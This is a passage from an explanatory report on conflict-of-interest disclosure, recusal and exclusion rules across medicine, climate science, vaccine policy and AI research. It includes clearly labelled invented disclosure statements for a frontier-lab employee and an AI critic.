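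They used OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, to find 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The articles had 1,210 authors. For each author, they looked for any year in which the person worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or collaborated with their employees. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources. They counted a paper as tied if at least one author had such a tie within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

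By this measure, 49% of the papers had ties to industry, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

They also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. About a third of these had an editor with a recent tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. In total, 194 of the 295 papers had an author or editor with a known tie.

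Reviewers are usually anonymous, so the study had to estimate how many had ties. Of 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 29.9% had a recent tie. If each of the other 101 papers had two reviewers, each with a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one of them had a tie would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. That would add about 51 papers and bring the total to roughly 83%. The study's own model gives 79.9%, with a plausible range of 74% to 85%. The study therefore concludes that only about one paper in five was likely to be free of industry ties.

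This definition of a tie is broad, since a researcher who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as tied even if the new paper is about X. Past collaboration of this sort was the most common tie. Few people would call it sponsorship, and some authors who declared no competing interests may have read their journal's rule more narrowly. The named reviewers were also few and had volunteered to be identified, so they may not be typical.

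But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers checked public records against academic editors' CVs, they found only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The 80% figure could overstate serious conflicts while undercounting ties overall.

Only 21% of individual authors had a tie. The rate for papers is much higher because a paper has several authors and because ties cluster among prominent people. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. Excluding people with ties would therefore remove many of the field's most published researchers. Recusal is also harder to arrange, since an editor would have few experienced, independent reviewers to choose from.

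### What readers do with a disclosure

Even if everyone complied, disclosure would help only if readers used the information well, and experiments have had conflicting results on whether they use it at all.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 269 American internists, who specialise in adult medicine. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes the design. The doctors read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's quality, through features such as sample size and blinding, and whether its funding came from a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no outside source.

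The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in the rigorous ones. But their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the trial was funded by industry as when it was funded by the NIH. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality trials by similar amounts for industry funding.

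People disagree about whether this was a mistake. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues worried that it was, because they thought a trial's credibility should depend more on its rigour than on its funding. The reply on NEJM's blog was that the doctors were right to be sceptical. A company can test its drug against a weak rival, switch to a more flattering outcome or leave a bad trial unpublished, and none of this would show in a summary of a large, blinded trial. The Cochrane results fit this reply. If bias enters through choices that don't affect a trial's visible rigour, it is reasonable to discount even trials that look rigorous. The experiment can't establish whether the doctors discounted them by the right amount.

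It also can't establish that anyone applies such a discount at work, because the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) points out that people in such studies often read several summaries in a row, which makes the differences in funding stand out, and that doctors know they are supposed to distrust industry. An earlier study that showed each person only one summary found no effect.

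John and colleagues ran their trial on real peer review at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal is one of more than 5,400 that require the ICMJE disclosure form, but it normally shows the forms to editors and not to reviewers. From June 2014 to January 2018, software randomly chose whether the first reviewer of each manuscript would receive the authors' disclosures, then alternated for later reviewers. Most papers therefore had reviewers with and without the information, which let the researchers compare reviews of the same paper. Editors did not know a trial was under way. The main analysis covered 1,150 reviews written with the disclosures and 1,132 without.

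The disclosures had no detectable effect on reviewers' ratings, which averaged 2.74 with them and 2.70 without on a scale from 1 to 5. Among papers whose authors reported a conflict, the averages were 2.96 when reviewers saw the disclosure and 2.85 when they didn't. Chance could explain that gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 points lower with disclosure to 0.26 points higher. If disclosing a conflict lowered ratings at all, the average reduction was probably no more than 0.05 points.

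Afterwards the researchers showed the disclosures to the reviewers who had not seen them and asked what score they would have given with that information. They asked the other reviewers what score they would have given without it. The hypothetical scores averaged 2.67, almost the same as the real average of 2.69. Yet the reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them.

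UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) attributes the result to a lack of guidance on how a conflict should affect a review. This is plausible, because a reviewer who learns that an author took consulting fees from a device company has no obvious way to decide how much to adjust the score. Alternatively, reviewers who had the whole manuscript may have felt they could judge the work directly, without using its funding as a clue to its quality. Loewenstein was harsher in a Carnegie Mellon University statement, arguing that medicine wrongly believes disclosure has dealt with its conflicts.

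The trial covered one journal and mainly measured scores. It did not test whether disclosures help editors choose reviewers, journalists decide whom to call, or later researchers group studies by funder, as Cochrane did. Disclosure may be more useful to people who study a whole literature than to someone reading a single paper.

### How disclosure changes the person who discloses

More worryingly, disclosure may make advice worse. The best-known evidence for this is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore.

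Some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar after a short look from a distance. Each estimator got a suggestion from an adviser, who could examine the jar closely and for longer. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In half of the pairs where the adviser had this conflict of interest, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

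| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess by the estimator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

The estimators did react to the warning. They guessed $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the conflict and $3.35 below it when they did not, an extra discount of $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the estimators' guesses were $1.33 higher on average with the warning. The estimators were less accurate and earned less, while the advisers earned more.

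Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for the higher suggestions. One is that an adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. The other is moral licensing, the feeling that a good deed earns permission for a bad one. Once the estimator has been warned, the adviser may feel that the estimator is responsible for any mistake. Both would raise suggestions, so the averages alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

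The set-up was also unusually likely to produce exaggeration. The advisers were strangers to the estimators, had no reputation to protect, could not refuse the payment that created their conflict of interest, and had no professional code of conduct. A safety researcher who exaggerates on a public forum, by contrast, may face criticism for years.

Later experiments changed some of these conditions. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. More advisers refused the conflict when they would have to disclose it, apparently because they liked being able to report that they had none. Sah found in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers worked under a norm of putting the client first and increase it when they did not.

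In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it could look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party, when people could decide in private, or when they had time to change their minds.

These findings are relevant to friendships between critics and lab staff. An employee who says over dinner "I have equity, so discount what I say" is being honest, but also makes it awkward for a friend to discount the advice. The critic would do better to weigh it alone the next day. A rule that takes effect before someone accepts a grant or equity may work better than one that applies afterwards, since it gives the person a reason to decline.

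It is unclear how far any of this applies to public registers. In *Greater Transparency of Oncologists' Pharma Relationships Needed* (MDedge, 2024), the cancer specialist Aaron Mitchell suggested that publishing payments to doctors may have had a perverse effect on them, but the laboratory evidence gives reasons to expect effects in both directions.

### Disclosure rules in AI research

AI conferences collect a lot of information from authors, but little of it concerns money. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Reviewers see the answers, according to the copy of the checklist in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). None of the questions in the 2025 version covered authors' financial ties.

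In its paper template, NeurIPS tells authors to declare funding and competing interests in the final version. They leave these out of the anonymous version that reviewers read, because a funder's name can reveal who wrote the paper. The conference also uses authors' listed employers and collaborators to help avoid sending a paper to an author's colleague for review. But nobody has a routine way to check the declarations, since AI has no counterpart to Open Payments.

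Several conferences also require authors to report the computing resources they used, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). This helps others repeat the work, but the amount of computing does not show who paid for it. For example, the computing statement in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* lists a bill of roughly $10,000 for access to AI models without naming the payer. Free or discounted access from a lab is a gift, and a small academic group may depend on it more than on a cash grant.

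General science journals apply their ordinary disclosure rules to AI papers, but those rules cover different periods. A critic who left a frontier lab three and a half years ago would have to declare the job in *PNAS* or *Science* but not in *Nature*, going by the disclosure periods used in the social media study.

The most thorough new standard is *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for behavioural and social scientists who use large language models. LMU's *How to ensure trustworthy research in the age of AI* reports that 80 experts contributed to the checklist's 14 items and that *Nature Human Behaviour* published it. The summary page *GUIDE-LLM checklist* lists competing interests among the required items.

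Disclosure covers ties to any company with a financial interest in language models: research funding, free computing or model access, current and former jobs, shares, and relatives who work there. Researchers should list these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the work.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) shows how a few lines can disclose who employs the researchers and who paid for the work. Marks works for NatWest, a bank, and did the research in a personal capacity. A Swiss public grant supported Vollberg and paid about $70 for model access. No AI company gave money, computing or access.

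The disclosure question in *GUIDE-LLM* covers only ties to organisations with a financial interest in language models, so a researcher paid by a campaign to halt AI development could truthfully answer "No". The ICMJE form includes a question about advocacy groups, which would cover this tie. A rule meant for both critics and lab employees needs both questions.

*AI Security Priorities*, whose authors' stake in the testing firm Irregular came up earlier, has a disclosure statement that is worth copying in several respects. Besides naming the employer and the shares, it identifies the recommendations that could enlarge the market for Irregular's services, such as standards for security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. It does the same for Everett Smith, a co-founder of Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the chapter on managing them.

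So readers know which pages to read most sceptically. RAND also gave the full statement to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome. It asked them whether the study's design could have favoured the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. To justify this, the statement cites research showing that disclosure sharpens reviewers' scrutiny. John and colleagues' trial found no such effect, but their reviewers received the disclosures without instructions. Giving reviewers specific questions, as RAND did, may work better, but nobody has tested this.

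However, the statement does not indicate how much the equity is worth. It also has no entry for the author employed by Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, although the title page shows the affiliation.

### Specimen statements for an employee and a critic

The following statements concern invented people and organisations. They combine the ICMJE and *GUIDE-LLM* questions with the practice of naming the claims that an interest could affect. The lab employee has written an article opposing compulsory outside audits of new models:

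> Maya Lindqvist has worked on safety testing at Ostrander AI, a frontier lab, since 2023. Her shares in the company make up more than half her savings. Compulsory audits could delay Ostrander's products and reduce the value of those shares. Ostrander paid for her time and for the computing used in the experiments in the second half of this article. Its legal and communications staff read the draft and asked her to remove one result about an unreleased model, which she did. Outside researchers cannot obtain the data. Her partner works for another frontier lab. In the past three years she has given $2,000 to a political committee that opposes new AI laws, and she has held no campaign role. Ostrander has not endorsed her conclusions.

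The critic has written a report arguing that the same company tests its models too little:

> Daniel Okoro is the paid policy director of the Brake Campaign, which seeks a halt to frontier AI development, and an unpaid board member of a group that lobbies for AI regulation. Donations to the campaign pay his salary and tend to rise after press coverage of AI accidents, so he may benefit if this report alarms people. He also earns royalties from a book on AI risk. He owns no shares in individual AI companies. The Wexcombe Foundation, which owns shares in two AI companies, supplied 60% of the campaign's income last year and did not see the report before publication. Ostrander AI, which turned Okoro down for a job in 2024, gave him free access to its model for the tests in this report and placed no conditions on what he could publish. A close friend who works at a frontier lab corrected technical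 errors in a draft.

Lindqvist gives her equity as a share of her savings because a dollar figure would mean little to readers who don't know what else she owns. Her disclosure of the removed result is probably the most useful part of her statement, since readers learn from it that the published evidence is incomplete. Some employers might forbid her to mention the result, but she could still say that the company reviewed the draft and had the power to require changes.

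Okoro's statement is just as long because critics have interests too. It includes his rejected job application, though this may seem petty, because ICMJE counts personal rivalries among the interests that can bias someone's work, and Ostrander's staff would probably bring it up anyway. His belief that AI is dangerous doesn't need an entry because the report makes it obvious.

Okoro doesn't name his friend or say which lab employs them. Full disclosure could get the friend fired, especially if the lab disapproves of talking to campaigners, and the reader mainly needs to know that the tie exists. If the friend had supplied the report's central evidence, disclosing only the tie would not be enough, and Okoro would need someone independent to check that evidence without exposing its source.

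Both statements would have to appear with the work when it is first published. Late disclosure forces contributors and readers to revise judgements they have already made, as happened when OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark became public after mathematicians had written problems for it.

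## Limits on roles: recusal, quotas and panel rules

A specialist who has run a company's drug trials for ten years knows more about the drug than anyone else on a panel, but she also has more reason to favour it. She keeps her vote if she only has to disclose the tie, but the panel loses her knowledge if it excludes her. Many bodies therefore let her present evidence and answer questions, but have people without ties chair the meeting, vote, draft the text or write the commentary.

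### Rules for guideline panels

Clinical guidelines tell doctors which treatments to offer, so a panel's wording can change a drug's sales across a country. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) set the American standard. It asks for panels that mix methodologists, clinicians and patients, and for candidates to declare their interests before they are appointed. Under its clauses on conflicts, which MAGICapp's *From the 2011 IOM Report* reproduces, members should explain how a conflict could influence particular recommendations, sell investments in affected companies, and leave those companies' marketing and advisory boards.

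The Institute preferred panels with no conflicts at all, but accepted that some panels could not work without specialists who earn much of their income from the treatments under review. It therefore allowed a minority of members, but not the chair, to have conflicts. This limit is loose, because seven members of a 15-person panel could have conflicts, and if they all voted the same way they would need only one more vote for a majority.

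The Guidelines International Network, an association of bodies that write guidelines, closed this gap in 2015. Its nine principles cover financial, intellectual and personal conflicts, according to the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest*. The limbic's *9 principles for managing conflicts of interest* reports that the network conceded some panels cannot avoid conflicts entirely. But under its eighth principle, nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. Such experts may still discuss individual topics, provided the panel hears a balance of opinion.

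Many guideline panels rely on Cochrane reviews. Cochrane's *Conflict of Interest policy* (2020) requires a review's first author, last author and at least two-thirds of its team to have no relevant financial conflicts. The earlier rule required only a majority, and Cochrane's *CoI Recommendations Paper* proposed the higher share for reviews registered after January 2020. A team of five now needs four authors without conflicts instead of three, but a team of six still needs four.

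| | Institute of Medicine | Guidelines International Network | Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may lead | A chair without conflicts | A chair without conflicts or, if that is impossible, a co-chair without them | First and last authors without financial conflicts |
| How many may have conflicts | A minority, and preferably none | Preferably none | Up to a third of authors, for financial conflicts |
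| Who may decide | The standards do not bar the minority from voting | Only members without direct financial conflicts | All authors, but company employees cannot be authors |

At first, panels fell far short of these standards. For a 2012 paper in *Archives of Internal Medicine*, Justin Kung and colleagues checked 114 guidelines, most of them written before the Institute published its rules. Fewer than half gave any information about conflicts of interest. Among those that did, 71% of chairs had a conflict.

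Some sponsors found unconflicted experts more easily than others. Jennifer Neuman and colleagues examined 14 North American guidelines on diabetes and cholesterol for a 2011 paper in the *BMJ*. Of the 288 panel members, 52% had a financial conflict, but the rate was 16% on government-sponsored panels and 69% on the rest. This difference undermines the claim that no suitable experts without conflicts are available, although the government panels may have accepted less specialised members and the study did not test whether their guidelines were better or worse.

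Panels with conflicts of interest may write more favourable guidelines, but the evidence is uncertain. Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled the available studies in the *BMJ* in 2020 and found that guidelines whose authors had conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device they assessed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so chance could explain the difference. The estimate is close to Cochrane's 1.34 for the conclusions of sponsored studies, but it rests on only 86 guidelines.

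Cochrane's experience also suggests that people overlook conflicts that don't involve money. Its policy required authors who were also editors in the group handling their review to declare that role and confirm that they had stayed out of the editorial process. Of the 260 reviews in the first six issues of 2019, 133 had an author in this position, and five of those declared it properly.

### Whether recusal changes the vote

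The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The committees vote in public and members' financial ties are recorded, so researchers can recount the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest.

For a 2006 paper in *JAMA*, Peter Lurie and colleagues, mostly at the campaign group Public Citizen, examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, and 28% of all voters did so, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. They also recounted the votes on particular drugs at 76 meetings, leaving out members with conflicts. This usually made the margin less favourable to the drug, but it did not reverse the majority at any of the meetings.

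A bias can exist without changing the result. Suppose three of a committee's 11 members have ties to the manufacturer.

| Full vote, for and against | Conflicted members' votes | Vote without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–3 | 3–0 | 5–3 | Still approves |
| 6–5 | 2–1 | 4–4 | Tie |
| 6–5 | 3–0 | 3–5 | Changes to rejection |

The margin after recusal is the full committee's margin minus the conflicted members' margin. In the first row, that is five minus three, which leaves the drug ahead by two. Recusal turns approval into rejection only when the conflicted members' margin is larger than the full committee's. This requires a close overall vote, a large conflicted group, or a conflicted group that voted heavily in favor.

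All three conditions held in February 2005, just after the period Lurie and colleagues studied. An FDA panel voted 17 to 15 that Merck could resume selling Vioxx, a painkiller it had withdrawn because of heart attacks and strokes. *The New York Times* reported that ten of the 32 voters had consulted for companies that made this class of drug. Nine of those ten voted for Vioxx, and without the ten, the panel would have rejected it by 14 to 8. Their votes also decided the result for Bextra, a similar drug from Pfizer. The FDA does not have to follow its panels. Two months later it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

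Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 paper in the *Milbank Quarterly* covered a much larger set of votes, 15,739 by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011, and separated different kinds of ties. Members with a financial tie only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members also tied to its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that chance could easily explain. The association was strongest for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, who had almost five times the odds.

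If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, these odds would imply about a 60% chance for a member tied only to that company, 54% for one also tied to its competitors, and 83% for one on its advisory board. Three members tied only to the company would therefore add about 0.3 votes to its expected total, and three advisory board members about one vote. Biases of this size can be detected across thousands of votes but rarely decide a single meeting, which reconciles Pham-Kanter's findings with those of Lurie and colleagues.

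As with the research on drug companies' meals, neither study can establish that the ties caused the votes. Ties to several firms may cancel out, or the people who have them may be eminent specialists whom every company wants to hire. Still, the pattern is a reason to ask whether a panellist's interests all favour one company, as they would for someone with shares in one frontier lab but not for someone with small grants from four.

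Recounting votes also misses persuasion. In the 8–3 vote, the three conflicted members may have talked two undecided colleagues into voting yes. In that case, the drug would still have passed 5–3 if the three had joined the discussion and then abstained. If they had stayed out of the room, the two colleagues would have voted no and the drug would have lost 3–5. A recount would suggest that the conflicts made no difference, even though they decided the outcome. This is a good reason to keep conflicted people from chairing a panel, since the chair has the most influence over the discussion. It is also a reason for a panel to hear its conflicted experts first and then deliberate without them.

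In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop seating employees of the companies it regulates as official committee members wherever the law allowed. The industry representatives on its drug committees already had no vote, so the change could affect only those committees' discussions and how impartial they appeared. Company staff could still attend and present their case like anyone else.

### Oil company employees at the climate panel

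The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has no comparable record of votes by individual authors. Teams of researchers write its reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line. An author's influence therefore comes from drafting, in particular from deciding which studies to mention and how much confidence to express in them.

The IPCC (2011) adopted its conflict-of-interest rules after an outside review recommended a "rigorous" policy for everyone directly involved in preparing its reports. The amended policy (IPCC, 2024) requires authors to complete a form before they start and update it every year. Each working group's bureau, or leadership, reviews its authors' forms and can refer difficult cases to a central committee. An author can resolve a conflict by selling the interest or by withdrawing from the relevant discussions and decisions. If neither resolves it,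 the committee may still keep an author who offers a "unique contribution", but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

The IPCC policy separates conflicts of interest from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. A conflict exists when someone could gain directly and materially from what a report concludes. A firm opinion alone is not a conflict, and the IPCC manages such opinions by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Only current interests count, such as a pending job application, and not the possibility of applying next year.

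Oil company employees have repeatedly tested these definitions. In 2017, 108 environmental organisations complained that senior employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, were helping to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming. In a letter, which Global Policy Forum's *ExxonMobil and SaudiAramco to write intergovernmental report on impacts of global warming* (2017) reprints in part, they pointed out that oil companies had financed climate change denial. Both employees were listed as lead authors when the report came out in 2018.

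In the IPCC's next full assessment, a senior Aramco employee was one of two coordinating lead authors of a chapter, and a long-serving Chevron employee was review editor of the energy systems chapter, according to Truthout's *IPCC reports analysis of fossil fuel industry excluded from policymakers brief*. Julia Steinberger, a lead author of the same assessment, called such conflicts untenable and objected that filling in a form does not remove them.

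The dispute returned with the assessment now in preparation. Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* that the economist Mustafa Babiker, who had worked for Aramco for almost two decades, would be a coordinating lead author. The Saudi government had nominated him. In March 2026 the IPCC (2026) reported that its conflict committee had reviewed 46 forms from members of its leadership, along with its working groups' annual reports on authors, and had identified no conflicts of interest.

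*The Guardian* then checked the biographies of 223 lead authors in the working group on cutting emissions. *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny?* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the investigation found 20 cases of concern, or about 9% of the authors. More than half involved Saudi institutions. Two authors worked for Aramco, and five worked for a research centre that the Saudi government funds and its energy minister chairs. The IPCC listed one of the Aramco employees, Diego Moya Pinta, only under an honorary position at Imperial College London. He is one of 14 lead authors on energy systems.

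The IPCC replied that a professional affiliation is not in itself a conflict and that the situations in question had been resolved, according to *11 investigadores del IPCC, señalados por sus vínculos con Arabia Saudita* (Agracia, 2026), a Spanish blog's repost of French coverage. The policy partly supports this reply, since Aramco would presumably pay Babiker the same salary whatever his chapter concluded, so he may have no "direct and material gain" at stake. But the policy is also meant to avoid situations in which a reasonable person might discount the IPCC's work because of a conflict, and it lists employment among the interests that authors may have to disclose. Kevin Elliott, a research ethics scholar at Michigan State University, thought the rules should definitely cover Moya Pinta's case.

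The IPCC keeps its forms confidential and must publish a conflict only when it makes an exception for an author who has one. So if it decides that an author's oil company salary is not a conflict, it never has to explain publicly why the author should stay.

One argument for including these authors is that the policy asks for teams with different perspectives and affiliations and a fair geographic spread. People who work in the oil industry also know things about energy systems that academics may not, and co-authors limit what any one person can do. E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* reports that two climate scientists made the point about co-authors when defending Friederike Otto, another coordinating lead author, whom opponents accused of bias against the fossil fuel industry. Anyone who accepts this defence for Otto should give it some weight for Babiker too. The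 cases still differ under the IPCC's definitions, since the complaint against Babiker concerns his employer, while a strongly held view counts only as bias.

Nobody has compared chapters with and without oil company authors, so their effect on the text is unknown. Babiker could contribute his knowledge as a reviewer or adviser rather than an author. The IPCC would lose little and would no longer have to defend his independence.

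### Who may write the commentary

From 1990, *The New England Journal of Medicine* barred people from writing editorials or review articles if they had any financial interest in a company whose product they discussed, or in a competitor. This rule was stricter than the one for research because editorials and reviews have no data of their own. Their value depends on the author's judgement about which studies to trust, and readers who need the article usually can't check that judgement.

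In 2000 the journal admitted that 19 of the 40 reviews of drug treatments it had published since 1997 had broken its own rule. Two years later its editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen, and executive editor, Gregory Curfman, relaxed the rule to cover only "significant" interests, which let an author accept up to $10,000 a year from a relevant company. They explained that the old rule had shut out too many experts, and that in two years they had been able to commission and publish only one review of a novel drug treatment.

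In May 2015 the journal questioned the reasoning behind such rules. Drazen wrote that suspicion between academic doctors and industry was bad for patients, because new treatments depend on the two working together. In three accompanying essays, Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and the journal's national correspondent, argued that critics treated a financial tie as proof of corruption, and that nobody had shown that strict rules improved patients' care. She thought the rules might even harm patients if they silenced the people who knew most about a treatment.

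Jerome Kassirer, Marcia Angell and Robert Steinbrook replied in the *BMJ* a few weeks later. Kassirer and Angell had edited the *New England Journal* while the strict rule was in force. The three argued that Rosenbaum had confused collaboration with commentary, since a researcher can work with a company on a trial without also writing the article advising other doctors what to think of the result. They noted that judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial stake, and that nobody takes this as an accusation of dishonesty.

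This answers Rosenbaum's complaint about stigma, but only partly answers her point about expertise. The *BMJ* had announced in late 2014 that it would stop accepting clinical education articles from authors with relevant industry ties, a policy that would test that point. A general medical journal can often ask a well-read doctor from a neighbouring field to write instead, but a journal covering a rare disease may find that everyone who treats it has worked with the same manufacturer.

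The evidence on commentary tends to support the strict rule. In a 1998 study published in the *New England Journal* itself, Henry Stelfox and colleagues examined 70 articles, reviews and letters about the safety of a class of heart drugs. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to their manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones. Nejstgaard and colleagues later estimated that opinion pieces by authors with conflicts were 2.62 times as likely to favour the product, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so the true effect could be very large or absent. As with the tobacco industry's reviewers, companies may have funded people who already agreed with them, but readers get a one-sided selection either way.

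### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

Conflict rules can also serve as a pretext. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines Americans should receive and when, and its advice affects which vaccines insurers must cover. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines.

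The committee already limited the role of members with conflicts of interest. A member running a trial for a vaccine company could contribute to discussions but had to abstain from votes on that company's products. Kennedy dismissed every member, including those with no declared conflict. He could have identified the particular members and votes affected, because the CDC had published members' declared conflicts online three months earlier.

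Kennedy had also claimed that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. The number appears to come from a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, which covered advisers on many CDC committees. It found that 97% of their disclosure forms for 2007 had at least one omission, but an incomplete form is not a conflict. More seriously, the report also found that 64% of the advisers had potential conflicts that the CDC had missed or failed to resolve, which would have given a critic in 2009 good grounds for demanding reform.

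Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, and Lurie worked together on a study of declared conflicts on federal vaccine committees, which *JAMA* published in August 2025. The share of members of the immunisation committee who reported a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. At the 2024 rate, a meeting of all 17 members would include, on average, fewer than one person with a conflict. Most of the remaining ties were research grants, and personal income from vaccine makers had almost disappeared.

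These figures depend on what members declared, and audits in other parts of medicine have found many undeclared ties. But even if the true rate were three times as high, only two or three members of a full committee would have had a conflict, and recusal would have been enough to handle those conflicts.

Kennedy named eight replacements two days after the dismissals. Two had earned fees as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, which makes several of the vaccines the committee reviews. A rule that covered only payments from manufacturers would miss this financial interest. In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, over the objections of the American Academy of Pediatrics.

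An official who wants different advice can always find a tie to object to, especially in a field where most experts have worked with industry. An advisory body can make this harder by defining conflicts and setting penalties in advance, applying these rules to each person and decision separately, and holding replacements to the same standard. It also helps if someone other than the official who receives the advice decides which members must step aside. The Guidelines International Network's ninth principle assigns that job to an oversight committee.

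## Barring industry from journals, conferences and negotiations

Recusal and quotas let experts with conflicts of interest take part within limits, while exclusion keeps them out. Exclusion can apply to a company, as when a government refuses to negotiate a tobacco law with cigarette makers; to the company's money, as when a journal rejects any study the company paid for; or to individual employees, as when a conference turns away a chemist because of her employer. These bans have different drawbacks, and some institutions that adopted one later added the others.

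### What the tobacco treaty allows

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) calls it the only convention of its kind explicitly intended to manage the risks posed by a particular industry. Its Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In November 2008 the member governments adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which explain how to do this.

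The guidelines allow officials to deal with tobacco companies "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate them, and say they should do so in public whenever possible. A health ministry that is writing rules for cigarette packets can therefore hear from manufacturers at a public hearing and publish the record. It should not accept a voluntary code in place of a law, let the manufacturers draft the rules, or give one of their employees a seat on an advisory committee. A government also should not send tobacco industry employees to the treaty's conferences, even if it owns the company.

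Governments still need information from the companies. The guidelines recommend that governments require tobacco companies to report their production, market share, marketing budgets and lobbying, and penalise false statements. A ministry with those powers can learn much of what it needs from the companies without giving them influence in return.

The guidelines justify these restrictions by citing a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so a successful health policy shrinks the companies' main market. The companies had also spent decades deceiving governments, partly through their research council.

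Compliance has been poor. By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure in line with the guidelines, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a study of 17 Indian states. But in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues found that governments had implemented only 16% of the recommendations, and that only 6% of governments had introduced more than half. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), a review of 100 countries by campaigners, found that scores had worsened in 46 and improved in 34. Only 14 countries had a register of lobbyists. RNZ (2025) reported that New Zealand's score had fallen furthest, after its government repealed strong tobacco laws and cited industry arguments to justify the repeal.

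It is harder to tell whether exclusion reduces smoking. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier edition of the index with tobacco policies and smoking rates in 30 countries. An extra 10 points of interference, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with a tobacco control score about 0.9 points lower, on a scale of 6 to 29, and a daily smoking rate 1.7 percentage points higher. But a government that doesn't care much about smoking will probably both meet the companies and pass weak laws, so the correlation would exist even if the meetings made no difference. The association with smoking also appeared only among men.

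### Journals that refuse tobacco money

In 2003 the *BMJ* published a study that found little sign that passive smoking kills. The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for part of it. The journal's editor defended publication, saying that the *BMJ* opposed tobacco but favoured debate, and that banning such research would be "antiscience".

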